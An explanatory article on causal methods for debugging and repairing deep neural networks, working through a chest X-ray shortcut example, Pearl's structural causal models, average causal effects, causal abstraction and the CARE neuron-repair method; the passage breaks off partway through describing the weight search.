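# Causal methods for debugging and repairing deep neural networks

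## What does it mean to debug a neural network causally?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Debugging one means finding out why it gives wrong answers, and repairing it means changing the trained network so that the wrong answers stop and its other behaviour stays the same. Causal methods for both tasks rely on intervention. An engineer sets one thing to a new value, such as a number inside the network, a patch of the input image, or the mix of the training data, lets everything else run as before, and measures the effect on the answer. Purely statistical methods identify what tends to occur alongside wrong answers, which may not be what causes them.

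Much of the interest in causal debugging comes from a failure in which a network scores well by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, then fails on inputs where the two don't occur together. Researchers have given this problem several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using different names rarely cite one another, although they all want networks to rely on the features that matter.

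### Bugs in the code and defects in the model

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small function that multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight (an adjustable number), adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple curve called the activation function. Its output is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer works on the activations of the one before, and the output layer gives the answer, such as a probability of pneumonia. During training, a loss function measures how far the answer is from the correct one, and backpropagation works out how to adjust each weight to reduce that distance. The network trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley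 and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 adjustable numbers.

A programmer can trace an ordinary program's wrong result back to the statement that caused it, but a trained network has no such statement. Largely the same weights produce its right and wrong answers, and a change that fixes one case can break others. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) attribute wrong predictions to a combination of the network's structure, the properties of the input data and the interactions among neurons, which makes it hard to trace an error to any one element. A wrong answer also does not prove that anything is broken. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) point out in *DeepLocalize* that no network can guarantee a correct classification every time.

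Some failures do come from a faulty line of code, because people write the code that trains the network. Wardat and colleagues describe a developer who asked on the forum Stack Overflow why a network would not learn. The code used a loss function unsuited to classification, and two layers lacked activation functions. Their tool monitors the values that pass between layers during training and looks for signs of trouble, such as weights that stop changing. It detected a fault in 34 of 40 similar faulty programs and located the fault in 21. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) calls fixing the training code program repair and adjusting a trained network's weights model repair. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) adds repair through the data, in which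 engineers retrain the network on examples chosen or generated to suit the failure.

Causal repair mostly concerns defects of the trained model, meaning measurable unwanted behaviour. Examples include unequal treatment of two groups of people and backdoors, which are planted rules that make the network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. Such defects can arise even when the code is correct, as is nearly always the case when a network relies on a misleading feature.

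### The hospital marker

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Technicians mark left or right with a metal token in the corner of the field of view, often in a way specific to their site. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on 99.95% of the NIH images.

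Zech and colleagues found that the hospital an image came from strongly predicted whether the patient had pneumonia. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 for guessing. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images. A pneumonia network trained on that pool reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Telling the hospitals apart cannot help rank patients within a single hospital, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from recognizing the hospital.

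Suppose, in a much simplified and invented version, that a training set holds 3,200 chest scans, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Hospital A takes in nearly all the serious cases. Its technicians place a token on 98% of scans, compared with 2% at hospital B.

| | Pneumonia, token | Pneumonia, no token | Healthy, token | Healthy, no token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,519 | 31 | 49 | 1 |
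| Hospital B | 1 | 49 | 31 | 1,519 |

Token and diagnosis agree (both present or both absent) in 3,040 of the 3,200 scans, or 95%. Suppose the scans also show a lung shadow in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of healthy ones, at these hospitals and at any other. A network that reads only the token is 95% accurate, compared with 90% for one that reads only the lungs. Combining the two does not improve accuracy, because the token is right about two times in three when it disagrees with the shadow. The most accurate rule therefore follows the token every time.

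Suppose both networks are then used at a new hospital, where technicians put tokens on half of the scans regardless of the patient's condition. The token now matches the diagnosis only 50% of the time, so the token-reading network's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%, which is no better than chance, while the lung-reading network's stays at 90%. Testing on new scans from hospitals A and B would not have revealed the problem, because the token predicts the diagnosis just as well on those scans. Delzer and Bender write that the data developers hold out for testing usually contain the same correlation as the training data, so accuracy looks fine until the network is used somewhere else.

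### Seeing a token and placing one

The vocabulary for such cases comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a structural causal model (SCM), as Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, sets it out, a function computes each variable from its direct causes and from outside noise. The scans need four such functions:

- hospital = f₁(noise)
- disease = f₂(hospital, noise)
- token = f₃(hospital, noise)
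- shadow = f₄(disease, noise)

Leaving the token out of the list of inputs to f₂ amounts to claiming that tokens have no influence on pneumonia.

An intervention, written do(token = 1), replaces the function for the token with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. In practice, staff at both hospitals would place a token on every patient. The probability of pneumonia under this intervention, P(pneumonia | do(token = 1)), differs from the probability among patients who happen to have a token, P(pneumonia | token = 1). The table gives both.

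For seeing, we calculate probabilities by counting scans. Of the 1,600 scans with a token, 1,520 show a patient with pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | token = 1) = 0.95. For scans without a token, P(pneumonia | token = 0) = 0.05, a difference of 0.90.

For doing, one has to allow for the hospital, which influences both the token and the disease. A common cause of this kind is a confounder. Pearl's adjustment formula compares like with like inside each hospital, then averages over the hospitals in their ordinary proportions:

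P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) · P(s)

At hospital A, 1,519 of the 1,568 patients with a token have pneumonia, a proportion of 0.969. At hospital B, 1 of the 32 patients with a token has pneumonia, a proportion of 0.031. Each hospital supplies half the scans, so P(pneumonia | do(token = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.969 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.50. The same calculation for patients without a token also gives 0.50. The average causal effect (ACE), which is the difference between these two interventional expectations, is therefore zero. The whole gap of 0.90 arose because 98% of the scans with tokens came from hospital A.

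The formula gives the right answer only if hospital is the sole common cause of token and disease, and the 3,200 scans cannot confirm that. Pearl insists on the general point: behind every causal conclusion from observational data stands at least one causal assumption that those data leave untested. (How much data from several hospitals can do to narrow the possibilities is a separate problem.)

Neither the token nor the lung shadow causes pneumonia, just as symptoms do not cause diseases in Pearl's example. A spurious feature therefore cannot be defined as one with no causal effect on the disease. The two features differ in the direction and route of their link to pneumonia. Pneumonia produces the shadow, so do(pneumonia = 1) raises the probability of a shadow from 0.1 to 0.9, but it leaves the probability of a token at 0.5. Since the body works the same way at every hospital, the link between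 disease and shadow should hold wherever the network is used, which makes the shadow a core feature. The token is spurious because its link to the disease depends on the admissions and habits of two particular hospitals and breaks when those change.

Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on where people mean to use the network, even when the disease causes the feature. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the scan. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that one network reached an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The disease leads to the drain at any hospital, through treatment. But a network that looks for drains is of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis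 have not been treated yet.

Interventions concern averages over many cases, whereas a counterfactual concerns what would have happened to one patient on one occasion if one thing had been different. Pearl defines a counterfactual by the same replacement of a function with a constant, but keeps all the background conditions fixed at the values they had for that patient. For example, if a healthy man's scan from hospital A has a token in the corner, the causal model implies that he would have been just as healthy without the token. Nobody can scan the same man at the same moment both with and without it, so this conclusion depends on the model.

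### One model of the world, another of the network

A trained network has a causal model in which the variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and the functions are the computations that connect them. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Neural Network Attributions* how to treat a network as a structural causal model (SCM) and compute the average causal effect (ACE) of an input on an output. They stated explicitly that their method finds causal relations inside the learned function, not causal structure in the data.

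For the network that reads only the token, this second model is the single equation output = token. The network outputs "pneumonia" when the token is forced to be present and "healthy" when it is forced to be absent. The token's ACE is therefore 1 on the network's output, but it is 0 on the disease. Both numbers are correct, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same quantity.

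Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use separate symbols for the true features of an object and the inputs fed to the algorithm. The two ordinarily have the same values, but an engineer can make them differ by feeding in a scan with the token erased while leaving the patient and the hospital unchanged. This requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs.

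The model of the world rests on assumptions about hospitals, patients and technicians, but the model of the network needs none, because every weight is on file and an engineer can rerun the computation at will. Counterfactuals that are hard to establish for the healthy man are therefore routine to test on the network. When an engineer erases the token from his scan and runs the network again, the answer changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy".

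Passive observation can still mislead. Among the invented scans, the token-reading network outputs "pneumonia" for 86% of those with a lung shadow and 14% of those without, so it appears to rely on the shadow. But if an engineer adds or removes the shadow and leaves the distribution of tokens unchanged, the network outputs "pneumonia" for half of the scans either way. The shadow has no effect on the output; it merely tends to occur with the token. Janzing and colleagues prove the same point about Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. They take a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, in data where the two inputs are always equal. The ignored input receives a nonzero share of the credit if the calculation conditions on observed values, but no credit if it uses interventions.

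A causal model of the network alone cannot show that relying on a feature is a mistake. "Output = token" and "output = shadow" are equations of the same form, and nothing in the weights records that one link will hold at the next hospital and the other will not. Saying that a network relies on a spurious feature therefore makes two causal claims. The first is that the network uses the feature, which is a claim about its computation that an intervention on the network can test. The second is that the feature is spurious, which is a claim about the world. Engineers who establish only the first might fault a network for using good evidence, and those who establish only the second might try to repair a reliance that does not exist.

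Zech and colleagues drew several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had the same rate, the trained network reached an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the first AUC rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. By setting the link between hospital and disease themselves, they showed that it caused both the rise and the fall. The size of the fall is uncertain because the Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730).

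Knowing a network's arithmetic exactly also has limits in practice, because its activations don't come labeled "token" or "lung". In the real X-rays, erasing a single marker would not have removed the cues to the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a network's internals by the rungs of Pearl's ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual). They argue that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next, and illustrate this with language models that refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes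 how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also affect it, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

A study of chest X-rays shows how easily one can draw a stronger causal conclusion than the evidence supports. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined attention heads, the components that let a transformer network weight some parts of an image more than others. One head out of 144 concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, in 123 of 200 X-rays. When the researchers painted over the text with plausible tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those images. This intervention supports the claim that the text drives the head, but it doesn't show that the head drives the diagnosis. In a network trained to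 diagnose chest conditions, switching the head off changed the predicted label about as often in images with the corner pattern (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). Switching off three suspect heads together changed the label in 9.8% and 11.7% of these images, respectively.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components carry the same signal, so removing a few makes no difference. That could be right, but their results fit just as well with a diagnostic network that doesn't use the text at all, and I see nothing in the three-head test that rules this out. Painting over the text and recording the diagnosis would be a better test; they report only how painting over it affects attention.

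### Where to intervene, and what stands in the way

Vares and Johnson sort causal repair methods by where each one intervenes. Feature-level methods work on the relation between inputs and outputs. One example they give is Py-Holmes, a debugging tool that generates altered versions of a failing input and compares the neuron activations they produce. Another is CausalAdv, which starts from a causal graph of the data and trains the network to depend less on non-causal features, to defend against inputs that an attacker has subtly altered. Neuron-level methods find particular neurons and change them. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, CARE, which finds the neurons that contribute most to a defect and adjusts their weights.

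This division does not match the one between the two causal models. A neuron-level method can work with just the network's own model, once someone has decided which behaviour is unwanted. Among feature-level methods, Py-Holmes needs only a network to run, but CausalAdv needs a causal account of the data and depends on that account's assumptions. The boundary between the two groups is not firm, and Vares and Johnson list the CARE paper in both.

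Their survey is a short workshop paper that compares methods only qualitatively, but its five open challenges are a fair guide to the difficulties. The first is the amount of computation required, which they warn grows exponentially with the number of variables and dependencies. This seems too pessimistic for testing neurons one at a time, because the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Combinations require far more tests, since a layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

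Causal discovery, which means inferring from data which variables cause which, is part of building the model of the world. It becomes unreliable when there are many interdependent variables. Even a modest scan of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and no single pixel is a token or a shadow. Vares and Johnson hope that learned representations, combined with expert knowledge, will supply better starting variables.

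The invented scans illustrate the trade-off with accuracy. Repairing the network so that it relies on lungs instead of tokens raises its accuracy at the new hospital from 50% to 90%, but lowers it at hospitals A and B from 95% to 90%. Anyone who tests the repaired network only at A and B will conclude that the repair did harm. Vares and Johnson suggest methods that optimise several goals at once, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy at A and B is worth giving up.

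Such decisions would be easier if causal repair had widely accepted measures of success, as research on robustness to attack does. Currently, one team might report how far the token's effect on the output has fallen and another might report accuracy at a new hospital, and there is no way to rank the two results.

The last challenge is integrating causal methods with standard training. Common deep learning software fits networks to correlations, and Vares and Johnson say that current repair methods require extensive changes to standard architectures. They would like to see causal components that engineers can plug into an existing network, which would leave fewer corrections to make after training.

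## How can a trained network be treated as a structural causal model?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that any feedforward network, in which signals run only from input to output, has the form of an SCM, with neurons as variables and the network's computations as functions. The inputs have no earlier layer, so noise from outside the network determines them. For a chest scan, that noise represents the patient, the hospital, the technician and anything else that shaped the image.

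The proof takes only a few lines because it mostly renames the network's parts. Substituting each layer's functions into the next removes the hidden neurons (those between input and output) and leaves a smaller SCM that links inputs directly to outputs. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* keeps the hidden neurons because it aims to repair them, and it extends the proposition to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Recurrent networks take their own earlier results as input, which would create loops, so an engineer first has to unroll them into a chain of time steps.

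The construction's one assumption about the data is that inputs do not cause each other. They may share causes, as when one rib brightens two neighbouring pixels. Under this assumption, forcing one input to a value leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

*Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier approach that approximated the network instead of using its own functions. It took the filters of image networks as variables, reduced each filter's response to a single number, and fitted regressions to predict each number from the layer before. As a check, it compared the accuracy of each fitted model with that of its network. The fitted model's accuracy was close to the network's in one case (0.902 against 0.910) but not in the other two (0.727 against 0.924, and 0.830 against 0.706). The last fitted model is a poor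 copy even though it was more accurate than its network, because a faithful copy would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Why intervening is easy here

*Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* gives a medical example for contrast. Age affects both how fast patients recover and who takes a drug, since young people may not need it and doctors consider it too risky for people over 70. To measure the drug's effect, researchers must run a trial or adjust for age and every other common cause.

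An engineer can overwrite one activation partway through a network's computation, let the later layers run, and then repeat the run on the same input with a different value. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask readers to imagine a neuroscientist who could record and alter any activity in a living brain with limitless precision. They point out that researchers often have this kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by the computation required.

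The measured effect is exact for the input used, but an average over many inputs estimates the average effect across all the inputs the network will receive. Scans from hospitals unlike those where the network will be used will bias this estimate, no matter how many scans are averaged.

### The effect of a neuron with many possible values

The ACE of a token compares just two states, present and absent. An activation can take any value in a range, so its effect needs some other reference point. For a neuron x forced to the value α, Chattopadhyay and colleagues define

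ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

where the baseline is the average of E[y | do(x = α)] over all values of α between the neuron's lowest and highest, each counted equally. A positive ACE means that forcing x to α raises the output above this average.

To estimate it, an engineer draws a sample of inputs from the data, runs the network on each with x overwritten by α, and averages the outputs. The engineer then repeats this for evenly spaced values of α and averages the results to get the baseline. With 1,000 inputs and 20 values, one neuron takes 20,000 runs.

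A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work by hand. Let t be 1 if a scan has a token and 0 if not, and let s do the same for a lung shadow. The network computes

- h₁ = max(0, 4t + s − 2)
- h₂ = max(0, 4t + s − 3)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a common activation function. In the invented scans from the two hospitals, token and shadow usually occur together:

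| Scan shows | Share of scans | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and shadow | 43% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Token only | 7% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shadow only | 7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 43% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output matches the token on every scan, so this is one way to build the token-reading network. Forcing t to 1 gives an output of 1 on all scans, and forcing it to 0 gives 0. The baseline is 0.5, so the ACEs are +0.5 and −0.5, and the token's effect is the difference between them, 1. Forcing s to any value between 0 and 1 leaves the average output at 0.5, so the shadow's ACE is zero.

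If the engineer forces h₁ to 0, the output becomes −h₂, which averages −(0.43 × 2 + 0.07 × 1) = −0.93. Among the scans where h₁ is already 0, however, the average output is 0. Forcing h₁ to 0 and observing it at 0 give different results for the same reason as in the hospitals: t and s are confounders, because they affect both hidden neurons. The engineer needs no adjustment formula, because forcing h₁ cuts its link to the inputs.

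Sampling is slow for large networks, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation. They evaluate the network once at the average input and add a correction for how sharply the output curves there. The derivation assumes smooth activation functions, and ReLU is not smooth. Suppose a faint token sets t to 0.4. Running the small network on the scans gives 0.6 for those with a shadow and 0 for those without, an average of 0.3. The approximation gives 0.1, because the function is linear near the average input and the correction is therefore zero. On a ReLU network, an engineer should check the approximation against some sampled values.

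### A gradient is a small intervention

The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's value changes. Backpropagation computes this for every neuron at once with little computation, so it is the obvious alternative to causal testing. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* rejects gradients for fault localisation on the grounds that conclusions drawn from them rest on "statistical correlations".

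In a deterministic network, that objection is mistaken, and the algebra in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own paper shows why. They define the individual causal effect of forcing an input xᵢ to α, when the network's actual input is u, as the output after the intervention minus the output before it. Set α to uᵢ + ε, divide the effect by ε and let ε shrink to zero:

[y(u with xᵢ = uᵢ + ε) − y(u)] / ε → ∂y/∂xᵢ

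This is the partial derivative, so a gradient is the effect, per unit of change, of a very small intervention on one input with the others held fixed. Unlike a correlation, a gradient can be computed from a single case and cannot result from a common cause. In the invented scans, the shadow has a correlation of 0.72 with the network's output, but its gradient is correctly zero on every scan.

The token's gradient is also zero on every scan. When the token is present, both hidden neurons are active and their slopes cancel (4 − 4 = 0), and when it is absent, neither neuron is active. Making the token slightly fainter therefore changes nothing, but erasing it reverses the answer. The gradient misses this effect because it only measures the effect of very small changes. Gradients with respect to h₁ and h₂ don't have this problem, because the output is the difference between the two, so the gradient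 predicts the effect of an intervention of any size.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also object that the gradient for one input depends on the values of the others. Their example is f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (5, 1000), where the gradient is 1,000 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, but they say x₂ contributes more. That is debatable, because setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 5,000, which makes them equal by that measure, and adding 1 to x₁ has a larger effect than adding 1 to x₂. The example is better evidence that an input's "contribution" is undefined until someone specifies which change to the input they mean.

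Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, addresses the locality of gradients by adding them up along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. On the path from a scan with neither feature to a scan with both, it gives the token 0.8 of the credit in the small network and the shadow 0.2. The shadow's share comes from points on the path where the token is only partly formed, which no real scan contains. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a similar error when they trained a recurrent network, to 98.94% accuracy, on generated sequences whose first three numbers all indicated the class. Integrated Gradients credited all three numbers, but the ACE of the third was zero. The ACE was right, because replacing the third number with noise changed none of the predictions on a million test sequences, while replacing the first changed 1,956 and replacing the second changed 9.

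### Neurons that back each other up

Testing one neuron at a time can miss a cause altogether. Suppose two hidden neurons, a and b, both equal 1 when a token is present and 0 otherwise, and the output is

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

On a scan with a token, the output is 1. Removing neuron a (forcing it to 0) leaves the output at 1 because neuron b is still active, and removing only b leaves it at 1 because a is still active. Removing both changes the output to 0, so an engineer who removed neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Researchers have reported similar compensation in language models.

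Here the ACE does better than removal, because it also covers forcing a neuron on. On scans without a token, forcing a to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. But a third detector, c, is enough to defeat it. Let the output follow the majority:

y = max(0, a + b + c − 1) − max(0, a + b + c − 2)

When a token is present, removing one detector leaves two active, so the output stays at 1. When no token is present, forcing one detector on leaves the other two off, so the output stays at 0. Setting a detector to an intermediate value doesn't change the output either, so all three neurons have an ACE of exactly zero, although together they determine the output.

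The remedy is to test neurons in combination. Each neuron can be in or out of a combination, so n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets, compared with n single-neuron tests. The smallest network in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* has 139 neurons, which gives about 7 × 10⁴¹ subsets.

Philosophers and computer scientists met the same problem in ordinary causation, for instance when two people throw stones and either stone would have broken the window. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality deals with what caused an outcome on one occasion. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, set out Halpern's 2015 version. A set of variables X, with the values they had, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

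- the variables did have those values and the outcome did occur;
- giving X some other values would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding a further set of variables W at the values they actually had;
- no smaller part of X would have been enough.

With the two detectors that back each other up, a alone fails the second condition, but {a, b} meets all three. Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives each variable a score of 1 / (|X| + |W|), using the cause containing that variable for which |X| + |W| is smallest. A lone detector scores 1, and the two that back each other up score 1/2 each. The three detectors that vote also score 1/2 each, because removing any two of them changes the answer. A variable that belongs to no cause scores 0.

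The score finds the redundant neurons, but computing it still requires searching the subsets. It also suits on-off variables better than activations. Almost any neuron with a path to the output may be able to flip the answer by itself if it is forced far enough from its usual value, and it would then score 1. An engineer has to limit the permitted values before the scores are informative.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues apply responsibility to ordinary Java programs, not to neural networks. Their variables are pieces of source code and their interventions are small edits. They sample edits instead of doing the full search, so when an edit changes how a test fails, the computed score is a lower bound on the true responsibility. On 827 real bugs, their tool ranked the faulty code first in 103 cases, compared with 89 for the best existing formula. Responsibility alone ranked it first in only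 50. The rest of the gain came from penalising edits that broke working tests or changed the code's meaning too much. The main comparison used only single-line edits, so it could not test whether responsibility works when faults mask each other, which is the theory's main appeal for networks.

### Values that never occur

Forcing h₁ to 0 in the small network gave an average output of −0.93, although the network's output on real scans is always 0 or 1. On those scans, the hidden neurons take only three pairs of values: (0, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). On a scan with both token and shadow, the intervention produces the pair (0, 2) and an output of −2. The calculation is correct, but no scan would produce this state without the intervention, so a repair based on it might correct behaviour that never occurs in use.

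As a precaution, engineers often use activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a run on another input. The neuron does take that value on some input, but the value may never occur alongside the other neurons' activations in the patched run. For example, copying h₁ = 0 from a scan with neither feature into a scan with both produces the same impossible pair of values for h₁ and h₂. Copying h₁ and h₂ together avoids this.

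Unnatural states do not always matter. Grant and colleagues, as described in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), distinguish two kinds of divergence from a network's normal activations. Divergence is harmless if the forced activations stray only in directions that don't affect the output. It is pernicious if it produces activations outside the network's normal range that do affect the output, because the effect then comes from a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

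### Which variables?

In the small network, the difference between the hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ represents the token, though neither neuron does so alone because both also vary with the shadow. A natural description of the network would replace the two neurons with one variable, "token detected". The theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions under which such a description is legitimate. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks.

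The theory compares a detailed model L (the network) with a simpler model H (the proposed algorithm). A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of H also has its own group of neurons, with no overlap.

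Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes four binary inputs and checks whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are either both true or both false. Its first two hidden neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when x₁ = x₂. Together, these neurons therefore correspond to one variable in the algorithm, "the first two inputs match". The next pair does the same for x₃ and x₄, and the algorithm compares the two results.

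They also give a second algorithm that computes the final answer straight from the four inputs and records separately whether the first two match. An exact translation links the two algorithms, but changing the variable "the first two inputs match" changes the answer in the first algorithm and has no effect in the second, where nothing depends on it. Whether a component counts as a cause can therefore depend on how someone divides the system into variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that exact agreement under interventions does not settle where in the network each high-level variable sits.

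*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger version of this objection. Researchers usually look for an algorithm's variables in a network by fitting an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate between two inputs and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can produce every possible answer. The activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variable itself and change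 the activations to produce the required answer.

Their experiments support this. They tested language models on identifying which of two named people receives something. With a flexible map, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, even in models with random, untrained weights. Those models could not do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store information linearly. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Another reply is to require that a map work on cases unlike those used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues argue that which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction, and Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible maps failed on sentences with new names. The second reply seems more promising,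 although how different the new cases must be remains a matter of judgement.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. They found a linear map that passed the swapping test, but it had combined two unrelated directions in the activations. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and shifting the activations along the other changed the answer by ten. Deleting both directions reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add, even though that variable could control the answer. Sutter and colleagues note that this conclusion is provisional, because language models can compensate for deleted parts, as b does for a.

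## How are the responsible neurons found and repaired?

CARE, the method from *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, treats every hidden neuron as a separate variable, so it does not have to choose which variables to use. It sets the neurons' values one at a time, ranks the neurons by how this affects the defect, and then searches for better weights for the highest-ranked ones. It does not add or remove neurons.

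An engineer first has to express the defect as something a computer can measure. CARE then works in five steps:

1. Check whether the network already has the required property, for example that it predicts high incomes for men and women at rates within 1 percentage point of each other. If so, stop.
2. For every hidden neuron x, estimate the interventional expectation E[y | do(x = b)], where y measures the defect.
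3. Rank the neurons by this number and keep the top 10%.
4. Search for new weights for those neurons. Stop when the property holds, when ten rounds in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 rounds.
5. Check the property and the accuracy again. Report failure if the property still does not hold or if accuracy has dropped by more than 3 points.

CARE's stated aim is a network that has the property and disagrees with the original on as few inputs as possible. But it measures disagreement by the difference in accuracy, which can miss changes in individual answers. For example, a repair that corrects 5% of the answers and makes another 5% wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, even though 10% of the answers differ.

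### Scoring the neurons

CARE uses one measure of each defect to rank neurons and another to search for weights. In the table, a "score" is the number a network outputs for one possible answer.

| Defect | y, for ranking neurons | Violation, for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Difference in the score for the favourable answer between two people who differ only in a protected feature, such as gender | Share of such pairs who get different answers |
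| Backdoor | Score for the attacker's chosen answer | Share of images with the trigger that get this answer |
| Broken safety rule | Score for the desired answer | Share of sampled inputs that break the rule |

A high y is bad for the first two defects but good for safety rules, and the paper does not explain how the ranking allows for this. Fairness also involves a third measure, because the checks in steps 1 and 5 compare whole groups instead of matched pairs. A network can treat matched pairs alike and still favour one group through some other feature, such as occupation, so a repair that succeeds in the search can still fail the check.

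The paper calls E[y | do(x = b)] an average causal effect (ACE), but it subtracts no baseline. It describes how to sample inputs while holding the neuron at b, but not how to choose b. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with three of the same authors, describes CARE's measure as an average over many sampled values of b. That would explain the missing baseline, because the baseline that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use is itself the average over b, so subtracting it would give every neuron a score of zero.

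Averaging over b can hide a neuron's effect. In the small token-reading network whose output is h₁ − h₂, suppose the defect is the output itself, which averages 0.5 without intervention. Raising h₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the average output from 1.43 to −0.57, but averaging over evenly spaced values in that range gives 0.43, close to the original 0.5. Doing the same for h₁ from 0 to 3 gives 0.57. A neuron with no connection to the output would score 0.50 and so rank above h₂, even though h₁ and h₂ together determine the output.

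The ranking is even harder to justify for fairness. If a single neuron carries the whole effect of gender on predicted income, forcing it to a fixed value gives a man and an otherwise identical woman the same score, so y drops to zero. If the ranking runs from highest to lowest, as the algorithm implies, that neuron comes last. The neurons at the top are those that widen the gap when forced, perhaps by switching on later neurons that respond to gender. Changing their weights might well narrow the gap, but gender does not reach the answer through them. Even so, in the paper's tests, fairness repairs based on this ranking reduced accuracy much less than repairs based on random or gradient-based selection.

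### Searching for new weights

CARE finds the new weights by particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each of its 20 particles is a complete set of candidate weights w for the selected neurons. In every round, a particle moves according to two rules:

- v ← ωv + r₁(p − w) + r₂(g − w)
- w ← w + v

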